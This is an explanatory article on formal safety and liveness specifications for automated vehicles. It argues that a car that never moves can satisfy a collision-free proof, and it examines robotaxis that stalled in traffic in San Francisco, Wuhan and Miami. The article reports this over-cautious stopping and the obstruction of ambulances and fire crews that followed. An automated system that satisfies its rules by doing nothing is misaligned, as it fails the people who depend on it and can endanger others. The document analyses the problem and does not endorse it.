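# Formal safety specifications that a stationary vehicle can satisfy, and how to require progress without losing the guarantee

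## Why can a vehicle that never moves satisfy a safety specification?

A formal safety specification is a mathematical statement of what a system must never do. Computer scientists first wrote such specifications for programs and digital circuits, because a proof covers every possible execution, not just the ones that were tested. Engineers of automated vehicles adopted the method, and they typically specify that the vehicle never collides. A well-known weakness of this rule is that a vehicle that never moves can satisfy it, so a correct proof of safety may apply to a useless vehicle.

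The car under study, which researchers call the *ego vehicle*, is waiting at the stop line of a side road to cross a main road that has no traffic lights. Its whole specification is "at all times, no collision", and its control software follows one policy, "stay stopped". As long as nobody drives into it, the car satisfies the specification, even though it never uses a gap in the traffic to cross.

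### Traces, controllers and notation

A *trace* is one complete, step-by-step history of a system and its surroundings, and it may be endless. At the intersection, each step records the position and speed of the ego vehicle and every other road user. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) write a trace as an infinite sequence of states, s₀s₁s₂…, and if a program halts, they repeat its last state forever. A parked car therefore needs no special treatment, because its position repeats at every step.

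A specification is a set of permitted traces. A *controller* is the program that chooses the ego vehicle's next action from what the vehicle has observed so far. The controller satisfies the specification if every trace it can produce is permitted, however the other road users behave.

*Verification* means checking that the specification permits every trace of an existing controller. *Synthesis* means computing a controller from the specification and a model of the car and the road. The stationary car is a bigger problem in synthesis. An engineer who submits a controller for verification presumably meant it to drive, but a synthesis algorithm may return any controller whose traces are all permitted, and "no collision" permits traces in which the car stays at the line.

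*Temporal logic* is a formal language for statements about time. Its four main operators are G for "always" (globally), F for "eventually" (in the future), X for "at the next step" and U for "until". With ¬ for "not", the rule at the intersection is G ¬collision, and the goal of getting across is F clear. The basic version, linear temporal logic, describes only the order of events. Timed versions attach an interval to the operator, so F[0,10] clear means "clears the intersection within ten seconds". "Until" is stricter than in everyday speech because "A until B" is false if B never happens.

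Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, surveyed how researchers use formal specification languages for driving and found that most of the papers specify only safety. The most common rules are to avoid collisions, to keep a minimum distance from the car in front, and to stay in the lane or on the road. A car parked in its lane follows all of these rules unless the car in front reverses, and it never exceeds a speed limit.

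The word "safety" here describes the form of a rule, not whether breaking it is dangerous. "Stay in lane for all times" is a safety specification, as Mehdipour and colleagues point out, although changing lanes is often acceptable and sometimes necessary.

### Safety and liveness

The distinction between safety and liveness comes from the study of computer programs that run several processes at once. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) separated two kinds of claim about such programs that need different proof techniques. A safety property is a claim that something will not happen, and a liveness property is a claim that something must happen. Lamport later recalled that he was generalising a pair of properties from Robert Floyd's 1967 work on programs that run a single process and stop. Partial correctness means that the program cannot stop with a wrong answer,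 and termination means that it does stop. A program that loops for ever is partially correct, because it never stops and so cannot stop with a wrong answer.

The safety property in Lamport's own worked example also holds when nothing happens. A producer process puts messages into a buffer that holds at most b, and a consumer process takes them out. He proves that the number of messages n always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b, so the producer never writes into a full buffer and the consumer never reads from an empty one. Two processes that never take a step satisfy this too, because n stays at zero. Lamport deliberately allowed executions in which the same process gets every turn, remarking that they must be ruled out to prove liveness but make no difference to safety.

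Alpern and Schneider turned the informal pair into exact definitions. A property P is a safety property if every trace that violates it does so irreparably at some identifiable point:

if σ is not in P, there is a number i such that the first i states of σ, followed by any continuation whatever, give a trace that is not in P.

The textbook *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008) calls such an opening stretch a *bad prefix*. If the ego vehicle hits a van at step 40, the first 40 steps are a bad prefix for G ¬collision, since nothing that happens afterwards undoes the crash.

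P is a liveness property if no opening stretch is ever beyond repair:

for every finite sequence of states α there is an infinite continuation β such that α followed by β is in P.

Only an infinite trace can violate F clear, because however long the car has waited, it might still go. An observer who has watched it stand at the line for a week cannot yet declare a violation.

Alpern and Schneider then proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For any property P, let P̄ be the set of traces whose every opening stretch can be continued into a trace in P. This is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L be the set of traces that are in P or outside P̄. Since P̄ contains P, the traces in both P̄ and L are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because any opening stretch α can be continued into a trace in L. If some continuation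 of α is in P, that continuation is also in L. If none is, α is a bad prefix for P̄, so every continuation of α is outside P̄ and therefore in L.

One traffic rule from the survey requires a car to stay below 25 mph until it reaches the sign that ends the work zone. The safety half of this rule is that the car never reaches 25 mph before the sign, and the liveness half is that it eventually reaches the sign. Alpern and Schneider split any "until" requirement the same way. A car that stops in the work zone and never moves again satisfies the safety half but fails the liveness half.

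Applied to G ¬collision alone, the construction gives a trivial liveness part. The rule is already a safety property, so P̄ equals P, no trace lies in P̄ but outside P, and L is the set of all traces, including the one in which the car never moves. The engineer intended G ¬collision together with F clear but wrote down only the first, omitting the only part that a parked car would fail.

### When doing nothing wins

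According to the newsletter Computer Things, a system that just sits there satisfies all safety properties. RWTH Aachen's lecture slides *Safety and Liveness Properties* explain that liveness is added because doing nothing easily fulfils a safety property.

A stationary vehicle does not satisfy every safety property. In a footnote, Alpern and Schneider argue that "the value of x differs in any two successive states" is a safety property. If x is the car's position, this property requires the car to keep moving, and a parked car violates it at the second state. A deadline has the same effect. If the car must clear the intersection within ten seconds, any violation is final once ten seconds have passed, so the rule is formally a safety property, and a car that waits at the line violates it.

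For a large class of safety properties, however, the slogan is a theorem. These properties meet Lamport's assumption, mentioned in the same footnote, that repeating a state a finite number of times never changes whether a trace has the property. G ¬collision meets it, but rules about the next step or about elapsed time generally do not. Suppose a safety property in this class permits at least one trace, s₀s₁s₂…. Then it also permits s₀s₀s₁s₂…, s₀s₀s₀s₁s₂…, and so on for any finite number of repeats. Every finite run of s₀'s therefore begins a permitted trace, so none is a bad prefix. A trace can violate a safety property only by having a bad prefix, so the property permits the trace that repeats s₀ forever.

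That argument freezes the whole world, and a parked car freezes only itself. For a standing vehicle in moving traffic, three conditions together are enough:

- Safe start: the rule holds in the state in which the vehicle begins.
- Available inaction: at every step, the vehicle has an action that leaves it where it is.
- Harmless surroundings: nothing that other road users do, and no mere passing of time, can make a standing vehicle break the rule, or else the rule does not count it when they do.

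The proof follows the pattern Lamport used for his buffer. A state is legitimate if the ego vehicle is at its starting point and the rule holds. Safe start makes the initial state legitimate. From any legitimate state, available inaction keeps the vehicle in place and harmless surroundings keep the rule true, so the next state is also legitimate. By induction, every state of every trace is legitimate, so the rule always holds.

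Staying parked satisfies the specification only if the car starts in a safe state, can remain where it is, and has harmless surroundings. A car stopped on a railway crossing with a train coming meets the first two conditions, since no collision has happened yet and the car can stay where it is. It fails the third because the train cannot stop, so the trace in which the car stays put contains a collision. Here the plain rule G ¬collision requires the car to drive off, even without a liveness clause.

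A car moving at speed cannot always avoid a collision by stopping. At 25 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25²/(2 × 8), or about 39 metres, to stop. If a broken-down lorry is 30 metres ahead and the next lane is free, the car must steer round the lorry and keep moving to avoid a crash. If the next lane is blocked too, the car is in what roboticists call an inevitable collision state, from which every possible trajectory ends in a crash.

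A stationary vehicle also fails a safety specification if it starts in an unsafe state. Suppose the rule is never to stand within five metres of a fire hydrant, and the car starts out parked beside one. The car breaks the rule in its first state, and driving off doesn't help, because that state is already a bad prefix that no later move can repair. If the engineer relaxes the rule to allow thirty seconds for leaving, the start becomes safe, but the car must then move away within that time to comply.

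Proofs about real control algorithms can meet all three conditions by construction. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) models a wheeled robot whose control loop lets it brake, remain stopped if already stopped, or accelerate along a new curve if the nearest obstacle is far enough away. One of the properties it proves, passive safety, requires a positive distance to every obstacle whenever the robot's speed is not zero. In symbols, v ≠ 0 → ‖p_r − p_o‖ > 0, where p_r and p_o are the positions of robot and obstacle. When v = 0, the "if" part is false, so the formula is true whatever the obstacle does. In the version with arbitrarily many obstacles, the robot also starts at speed zero, so the start is safe too, and the option to remain stopped allows inaction.

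If we delete the third choice, acceleration, from the program, the robot never leaves its starting point, and the safety theorem still holds. Baier and Katoen state the general reason as a theorem: if every trace of one system is also a trace of another, the first system has every property of this all-traces kind that the second has. Deleting a choice only removes traces, so it cannot make the safety theorem false.

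Mitsch and colleagues observe that it is easy to design a controller that is only safe, by never moving, or only live, by driving at full speed toward the goal and ignoring every obstacle. They therefore prove separately that the robot can reach a waypoint and pass an intersection.

### Three faults that look alike

"The proof went through and the car is useless" can describe quite different situations, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

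The model may have no traces. Suppose an engineer verifies the crossing under two assumptions, that the approaching vehicle travels at 20 m/s and that no vehicle on that road exceeds 15 m/s. No trace satisfies both assumptions, so every claim about all traces of the model is true. The engineer could also prove that a car that pulls out without checking for traffic never collides.

*Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (Roohi, Kaur and colleagues, 2018) formalises part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules published by the company Mobileye in 2017, as a challenge for verification software. To prove a policy safe in this benchmark, one shows that no motion of the cars starts in a non-dangerous state, follows the policy and contains a collision. The paper notes that the simplest policy that passes is "false", a condition that no motion can satisfy,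 so no counterexample can exist.

A controller may also run in a sound model and never move the car. Baier and Katoen give the classic software example, in which two processes share a resource that only one may use at a time. An algorithm that never lets either process in satisfies this mutual exclusion rule, though they add that such an algorithm "is certainly not intended". An intersection poses much the same problem, with the patch of road where the paths cross as the shared resource. They therefore require that a waiting process eventually gets in. They also show a subtler failure, in which the first process enters again and again while the second waits for ever, like a car on the side road while the main road flows freely.

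A rule that looks reasonable can also unintentionally keep a vehicle stationary. Roohi and colleagues read the 2017 text of RSS as forbidding a car from ever moving forward again once it had come too close to the car in front and braked to a halt. They left that clause out of their version because they considered it too restrictive for any real road.

The remaining fault is a controller that moves, but far less often than it safely could. Suppose the ego vehicle needs six seconds to cross a one-way main road, where vehicles travel at 15 m/s and arrive at random, one every five seconds on average. An approaching vehicle covers 90 metres in six seconds, so a free stretch of 150 metres, or ten seconds, leaves a fair margin. An over-cautious controller requires 500 metres, or about 33 seconds. The average wait is (e^(λτ) − 1 − λτ)/λ, where λ is the arrival rate and τ is the required gap in seconds.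 Both controllers are safe and eventually cross, but the average wait is 22 seconds with the 150-metre rule and about 65 minutes with the 500-metre rule.

Three yes-or-no questions separate some of these cases. The table's last row shows the opposite trivial controller, which drives at full speed toward the goal in a model where a collision does not stop the car.

| | No collision on every trace | Crosses eventually on every trace | Crosses on at least one trace |
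|---|---|---|---|
| Model without traces | yes | yes | no |
| Car that never moves | yes | no | no |
| Car that waits for 500 metres | yes | yes, if such a gap always comes | yes |
| Full speed at the goal | no | yes | yes |

Adding a liveness requirement such as F clear rules out the motionless car but not the empty model, which has no traces and so satisfies both F clear and G ¬collision. Ruling out the empty model requires checking that a suitable trace exists. In the logic that Mitsch and colleagues use, [α]φ means that φ holds after every run of program α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ holds after at least one. Their waypoint theorem uses both to state that at least one run brings the robot into the goal region and that no run takes it out at the far end.

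A theorem of the "at least one run" form establishes only that some sequence of safe choices arrives. The robot's control loop also allows braking and remaining stopped at every iteration, so an implementation that always chooses to remain stopped is still permitted.

Roohi and colleagues went through a similar series of repairs. They first ruled out the policy "false", which no motion follows, by requiring that at least one motion follow the policy. A policy could then still admit only a single exact trajectory, which no physical car can reproduce, so they required that all sufficiently similar motions follow the policy as well. A policy under which no car moves still passes that test. To exclude it, they suggest requiring that every car's position eventually exceed any bound. That still allows a policy that moves one car at a time, so they also suggest requiring that there always be later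 periods in which all the cars are moving at once. They acknowledge that the list has no natural end, writing that the constraints on it "should be determined using experience or simulation".

None of those additions would reject the car that waits for a 500-metre gap, because it does cross, goes on to cross other roads, and shares the road with other moving cars. The problem is that it waits 65 minutes, and a requirement needs a numerical limit to rule that out while allowing a 22-second wait.

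## Is a stationary vehicle in fact safe?

The over-cautious car waits 65 minutes at a stop line, where other drivers expect to find a stationary car. If it stopped halfway across the main road instead, a van might hit it. Some safety rules would count that collision as a violation, but others never count a collision against a stopped vehicle.

### Which collisions count

*From Safety to Guilty & from Liveness to Niceness* (Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer, 2014) points out that no controller can guarantee "never collide" if other road users may drive into the vehicle on purpose. It proposes a weaker standard based on blame, under which a robot behaves correctly if it never causes a collision, even if it is involved in one. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rests on a similar idea.

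Mitsch and colleagues proved four versions of safety for their wheeled robot. The versions differ in which collisions count and in their assumptions about other agents.

| Notion | What the robot must ensure | What the proof assumes about obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never touches an obstacle | They never move |
| Passive safety | It touches no obstacle while it is moving | They have a known top speed |
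| Passive friendly safety | As passive safety, and it stops only where others have room to stop too | They have a known top speed, minimum braking power and maximum reaction time |
| Passive orientation safety | As passive safety, but only for obstacles in its field of view | They have a known top speed |

Under static safety, a parked robot avoids every collision because nothing else in the model moves. That assumption fails in traffic.

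Passive safety assumes only that obstacles move no faster than a top speed V, but it excludes collisions that happen while the robot is stationary. A robot that never moves therefore satisfies it, even if a lorry hits it.

There are good reasons for ignoring these collisions. If every road user obeyed passive safety, nobody would collide, because a collision needs at least one moving party. If others don't obey it, the robot is at least stationary when they hit it, which makes the impact smaller. The rule also requires a robot moving at speed v_r to stay more than v_r²/2b + V·v_r/b from every obstacle, where b is its braking rate. The first term is the robot's braking distance, and the second is how far an obstacle with maximum speed V can travel toward it while it brakes.

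Engineers also use the exemption in testing. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, searched simulated traffic for situations in which a car with a neural-network vision system hits something. Their specification has the form G(v > ε → no collision), where ε is a small speed threshold, so contact at or below that speed does not count. They give each run a score that is positive if the run satisfies the specification and increases with the margin. A car that never moves always scores at least ε, so it would pass every test, including one in which a pedestrian walks out between parked cars, turns round and comes back across the road. The exemption suits their purpose of finding collisions that the car could have avoided.

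Passive safety can also force a moving robot to brake when another vehicle comes up close behind, because the robot no longer has the required distance. Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer note that braking makes it harder for the follower to avoid a collision, and the robot could often have driven away instead. Passive orientation safety avoids this problem by holding the robot responsible only for obstacles that it could see when it chose its current path. However, the robot must always be able to stop before it leaves the area it could see at that moment. The follower is responsible for a collision from behind, much as it usually is in traffic law.

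### Stopping where others cannot

Mitsch and colleagues themselves object that passive safety allows a robot to "go kamikaze" by stopping where others cannot avoid hitting it. Their 2014 paper gives the example of a robot that moves quickly to a stop right in front of a train. Under passive safety, the train is to blame because it was still moving.

The same thing can happen at the intersection. Suppose the ego vehicle pulls out at 5 m/s as a van approaches along the main road at 15 m/s, and both can brake at 8 m/s². The ego vehicle needs 1.6 metres and 0.6 seconds to stop, and the van covers 9.4 metres in that time. If the control software reacts without delay, passive safety requires a distance of about 11 metres when the ego vehicle starts to brake. Suppose the van is then 11.5 metres from the spot where the ego vehicle will stop. The van needs 14 metres to stop, so even if its driver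 brakes at the same instant, it hits the ego vehicle at about 6 m/s. The ego vehicle has already stopped by then, so it has not violated passive safety.

Passive friendly safety, which Mitsch and colleagues took from a 2009 paper by Kristijan Maček, Thierry Fraichard and others, requires enough room for the van to stop as well. The additional distance is V²/2b_o + τV, where b_o is the least braking power an obstacle may have and τ is the longest time it may take to react. With a reaction time of one second, the additional distance in the example is 14 + 15 = 29 metres, so the ego vehicle must be 40 metres from the van instead of 11.

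This repair requires more knowledge about other road users. For passive safety the engineer needs only their top speed, but here the engineer must also know how hard they can brake and how quickly they react. The same bounds have to cover every obstacle, so if one of them is a train that travels at 30 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s², the reserve must include 450 metres for braking alone, even when the obstacle is a bicycle. An engineer can avoid this by modelling different kinds of obstacle separately, which Mitsch and colleagues also show how to do, but the robot must then be able to tell them apart. The guarantee that nobody is hit also still depends on the obstacle braking. If the robot leaves enough room to stop and the driver chooses not to, the driver is to blame and the robot counts as safe.

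A robot that never moves also satisfies passive friendly safety. The passive part holds because its speed is zero. The friendly part requires that if the robot is stationary and an obstacle is further away than the reserve, the obstacle can stop in time. This is true for any stationary robot because the reserve is defined as the distance an obstacle needs to stop. If the obstacle is already closer than that, the condition is not met, so the requirement holds automatically.

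Mitsch and colleagues give that formula in their overview, but they word the condition more strictly where they prove the theorem, requiring the reserved room itself to persist. Read literally, the stricter version would fail whenever somebody drove up to a parked robot, so the overview's wording is probably the intended one. The theorem assumes that the robot starts with the reserved room around it, which excludes a car that starts out parked on a railway line with a train close by.

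Speed and distance at the moment of impact are also not always enough to determine blame. Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer compare a rear-end collision in which the front car cut in and the car behind could not brake in time with one in which the driver behind had fallen asleep. The two collisions are indistinguishable at the moment of contact, but the front car is to blame only in the first. Mitsch et al. conjecture that a model has to record how such situations arose. They also describe a case in which a car hits a third car while swerving to avoid one that cut in front of it, so the driver who caused the crash is not involved in it.

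### Inevitable collision states and the minimal risk condition

A vehicle is in an inevitable collision state, a concept Fraichard and his colleagues also developed, if every trajectory open to it ends in a crash. The test is the same whether the vehicle is standing or moving. Suppose a car has stopped on a railway crossing, must travel 10 metres to clear it, and can accelerate at 3 m/s². It needs 2.6 seconds, in which a train at 30 m/s covers 77 metres. The car can still escape by driving off if the train is further away than that, but if the train is nearer, the collision is inevitable. The car's speed is zero in both cases, so passive safety does not distinguish between them.

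Avoiding every inevitable collision state would be a much better safety rule, but it requires predicting what everybody else will do. If the model allows other drivers to do anything within their top speed, one of them could chase down and ram the car almost anywhere, so nearly every state on a road would be an inevitable collision state. PassAvoid, a navigation scheme that Mitsch and colleagues discuss, is designed for completely unknown environments, so it uses the weaker rule of passive safety, which avoids only states in which the robot cannot brake to rest before a collision. Passive friendly safety also forbids the robot to put others into an inevitable collision state when it stops.

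Standards for driving automation also treat stopping as the fallback. J3016, the SAE International standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls the stable, stopped state a *minimal risk condition*. The user or the automated system brings the vehicle to this state to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At Level 4, the level of today's robotaxis, the automated system must do this without human help.

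"Minimal" is relative to what the vehicle can still do. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, write in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that such a stop might mean pulling over to a safe place, or even stopping in a travel lane if conditions are favourable. They add that the hardest part is often recognising that the vehicle has left the conditions it was designed for. The vehicle keeps driving if it fails to notice this, and stops in traffic unnecessarily if it is too quick to suspect it.

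### Harm without a collision

A stationary vehicle can do harm even if nobody hits it. Koopman and Widen start from reports that robotaxis had obstructed emergency crews in San Francisco. Often the vehicle had immobilised itself as a precaution in a situation it could not handle. Stopping lowers the vehicle's own crash risk but may raise the risk for somebody waiting for an ambulance.

There is little evidence of injury. The city's emergency responders reported at least 55 incidents of interference, and the fire department later raised the number to 74. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that none had been definitively shown to have harmed anyone, but argue that the incidents still created risk by delaying crews and distracting them from the emergency. The reports don't include a count of how often human drivers obstruct the same crews, so they show that the problem exists but not that robotaxis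 are worse than human drivers.

Koopman and Widen's argument is mainly about definitions. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, counting only risks of injury to people from malfunctioning behaviour. A robotaxi that stops as designed is not malfunctioning. A companion standard, ISO 21448, also covers hazards that occur when a vehicle works as designed but the design is inadequate. Koopman and Widen object that it is still based on the assumption that losses come mainly from crashes. UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, counts a wider range of losses, but it lets whoever writes the *safety case*, the documented argument that the vehicle is safe, define what "safe" means.

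They propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints, rather than as getting one measure of risk low enough. A *safety constraint* is any limitation that stakeholders impose on risk or on other aspects of the system. A low enough risk of crashing would normally be one constraint among several. They extend "loss" to include negative effects on society, and add that the "allocation of blame does not affect whether a loss occurred". Under passive safety, by contrast, whether a collision counts depends on who was moving.

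One of Koopman and Widen's example rules would require a vehicle to pull out of the travel lanes when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, regardless of the collision risk its software estimates. An engineer could write this as G(siren nearby → F[0,20] out of lane), choosing twenty seconds as the limit. The deadline makes the rule a safety property, and a car that stays stopped in the lane violates it. A car that never leaves its depot satisfies it, along with any other constraint on where a vehicle may stop. Their definition can therefore rule out stopping in bad places, but it requires a vehicle to make journeys only if some stakeholder adds that as a constraint. They offer their definitions as the start of a discussion.

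### How often other drivers hit automated vehicles from behind

If automated vehicles often stopped unnecessarily, we would expect other drivers to hit them from behind. People have suspected this since the early trials. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026; ADS stands for "automated driving system") cites an analysis of Californian reports from 2014 to 2017. In most of the crashes, another driver hit the automated vehicle from behind, usually while it was stopped or nearly stopped.

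The best recent comparison with human drivers is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. It uses the crash reports that operators have had to file with the US road-safety regulator since 2021. Teoh and colleagues kept only crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and compared them with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas and years. Only Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, published the mileage needed to calculate rates. Per mile, driverless Waymo vehicles ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often.

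According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo had 64 police-reportable driverless crashes of all types in about 50 million miles, while the human drivers in the comparison covered about 222 billion miles. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, gives the overall rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. If crashes happen independently, a count of 64 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49 to 82, or 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles, which is far below the human rate.

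The 40% figure is less certain, because only some of the 64 crashes were of that type. If there were 25 of them, the same calculation would put the reduction between 11% and 61%. These intervals account only for chance, not for mistakes in judging which crashes the police would have heard about. Results may also vary by city. ScienceBlog, summarising a study of Waymo's crashes up to January 2025, mentions a slight increase in Phoenix in crashes where another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind.

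Jang compares the mix of crashes rather than their rate, so the study needs no mileage data and can include other operators. In the more severe rear-end crashes, those with an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, automated vehicles hit another vehicle 0.121 times as often as another vehicle hit them (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers the ratio is 1, since every two-car rear-end crash has one striking car and one struck car. The IIHS figures imply a similar ratio for Waymo, 0.09/0.60 = 0.15, but both studies draw on the same federal reports, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

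A ratio that low could mean that automated vehicles rarely hit anyone, or that others hit them unusually often, for example because they brake abruptly. Jang checks for the second possibility by looking at how many vehicles were stationary when they were hit from behind. The share was 52% for automated vehicles and 65% for human-driven cars, and Jang concludes that the data show no sign of the problem. This check would miss the most likely form of the problem, though, because a car that brakes hard for no reason is often still moving when the follower hits it.

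In other types of crash, automated vehicles were stationary far more often than human-driven ones. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling the same way, 65% of the automated vehicles were stationary at impact, compared with 6% of human-driven cars. When one vehicle turned into the path of another, the shares were 42% and 5%. Automated vehicles may be stopping in places where other vehicles hit them. But the same pattern would appear if they had become very good at avoiding crashes while moving, because most of their remaining crashes would then happen while they were stationary.

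The IIHS rates also omit most crashes in which the automated vehicle was stationary, because they are too minor. Teoh and colleagues judged only 14% of these crashes to be possibly police-reportable, compared with 43% of those in which the vehicle was travelling at 11 to 44 mph. The rear-end figures also leave out harm that a stationary robotaxi causes without being hit, such as when a driver swerves round it and hits another car, or when it delays an ambulance.

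The figures count against the claim that needless stopping has made driverless Waymos more likely than human drivers to be in a serious rear-end crash. They don't show whether the reduction would have been larger than 40% if the vehicles had stopped only when they had to. Researchers would need to know why each vehicle had stopped, and for that they depend largely on the operators' narratives. Jang found that these narratives can mislead. When a language model classified crashes from the text alone, it recognised only 7 of the 26 cases in which the recorded contact points indicated that the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle.

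## What have robotaxis stopped in traffic shown?

Robotaxis have also stopped in traffic without anyone hitting them, and in some of these cases the operator, the police or a passenger has explained why. Some cars were waiting for permission to go and others had broken down, though a bystander may not be able to tell which.

A stalled robotaxi shows the problems that stopping causes for other people, and what the designers had the car do when it could not continue. It doesn't prove that an engineer wrote a faulty formula, because neither Waymo nor Baidu, the Chinese company that runs robotaxis in Wuhan, has published a formal specification of how its cars must behave.

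### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everybody stops and then takes turns. The company wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published in the following days, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car sometimes asks staff to confirm that it can safely go. The outage produced so many requests at once that staff fell behind, and some cars sat at intersections waiting for an answer.

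Waymo (2026) gave more detail in January, in reply to questions from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxis to carry passengers. Some signals failed as early as noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 pm the number of requests rose well above normal and answers took longer. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service and increased its efforts to park the cars or call them back to the depot.

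Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases somebody had to retrieve it, which happened at least 63 times according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. SFCTA also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure must count stops, since only 829 cars were in the area. Waymo points out that the total may include stops that weren't at dark signals, such as those in ordinary traffic jams or behind another stationary vehicle.

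In temporal logic, one could write the rule for a car that has asked for help as ¬enter U confirmed, meaning that the car does not enter the intersection until somebody confirms. This formula is an illustration, not Waymo's code. The safety half of the rule is that the car never enters before the confirmation, which the car can guarantee by waiting at the stop line for as long as nobody answers. The liveness half is that the confirmation eventually comes, which depends on the staff.

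How long it waits depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose that N cars each drive for an average of Z minutes between requests, and that the staff can answer at most μ requests a minute. Once the staff are fully occupied, the average wait is

W = N/μ − Z.

Waymo has declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars, so the staff capacity in this example is invented. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and 800 cars are on the road, roughly as many as drove in the outage area. If each car requests help once every 30 minutes, the fleet sends at most 27 requests a minute and the staff keep up. If dark signals shorten the interval to 10 minutes, 800 moving cars would send 80 requests a minute, and the queue would grow until only 400 cars were still moving. Those 400 would send the 40 requests a minute that the staff can answer, while the other 400 would wait an average of 10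 minutes each.

With the same staff, a fleet of 300 cars would have almost no queue even during the power cut, while with 1,600 cars the average wait would be 30 minutes. This fits Waymo's explanation that it introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale.

Waymo said its staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there send requests less often, which increases Z. It also said an alert now warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Both changes make a long queue less likely, but Waymo did not describe any new action for a car whose request goes unanswered.

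Philip Koopman, a safety engineer, told Fortune (2025) that the cars did not appear to have had a software failure, and called the event an "operational management failure". He said operators generally program such cars to stop and ask for help when unsure. On this view, the cars did what their designers intended, but the company had not prepared for so many of them to do it at once.

Before Waymo published its explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered several possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The power cut might have disrupted wireless communications, the cars might have rejected advice from staff, or Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly, so that delays grew faster than the staff shortage alone would explain. Waymo's account is closest to the last of these. Smith also noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. If staff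 first answer a request from the car at the back of a line, that car still can't move, and the formula above does not include this extra delay.

### Emergency services and passengers

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) presents, on behalf of the emergency services, three cases from the city's records in which a Waymo car got in the way of the fire department. A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance that had been dispatched at 5:14 pm. City staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 pm and again at 5:55 pm, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At about the same time, another Waymo car blocked a unit on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue. Mass Transit (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about it at 5:46 pm. A dispatcher was still on hold with the company at 5:53 pm.

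The other case happened at the burning substation, where the first unit arrived at 2:20 pm and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move the car to make room for more units. According to Waymo, the surge in requests began more than two hours later, so the backlog probably did not cause this stop.

Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The SFMTA found 42 separate reports of incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stopped Waymo car blocked city buses or trams, delaying one by 41 minutes. Most of the reports came between 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, so the streets did not clear quickly once Waymo stopped taking new passengers.

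The SFMTA acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effect of the stalled cars from that of the power cut. Emergency operators took about 40% more calls than on an average day, and most were unrelated to automated vehicles. But city staff had more urgent work than recording stalled cars, so the SFMTA believes its records miss many of them. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, while the city found at least four such incidents. The SFMTA does not attribute any injury to the delays.

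### Wuhan, Miami and Culver City

On 1 April 2026, police in Wuhan said that more than 100 robotaxis had stopped because of a "system malfunction", a preliminary finding that they did not explain further. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*, Baidu, which operates the cars, had no immediate comment. So many cars stopping on one evening suggests a shared cause, such as a failure in a central service.

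Some of the cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and their passengers were afraid to get out. Another passenger read on the car's screen that staff would arrive in five minutes. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed the emergency button, was told that staff were on their way, and eventually got out without help. There were no reports of injuries.

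In Miami Beach, a bystander filmed two Waymo cars stopped at an intersection while traffic built up behind one of them. The 21-second video ends when one of the cars turns right. Miami New Times could not establish when this happened. The bystander thought the cars were waiting for each other, which is plausible, but Waymo had not confirmed it.

The same article describes a longer stop on a ramp to the MacArthur Causeway, which links Miami with Miami Beach. A passenger said that the car reached the edge of its service area, stopped diagonally across the lane and kept them there for 45 minutes. Neither the highway patrol nor a Waymo technician would move it, and a tow truck took it away.

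In Culver City, near Los Angeles, witnesses filmed Waymo cars repeatedly getting stuck at one corner as they tried to turn right. FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City*, based on interviews and observations on 4 March 2026, did not identify the cause, which might have been the kerb, the pedestrians, the timing of the signals or a more general software fault.

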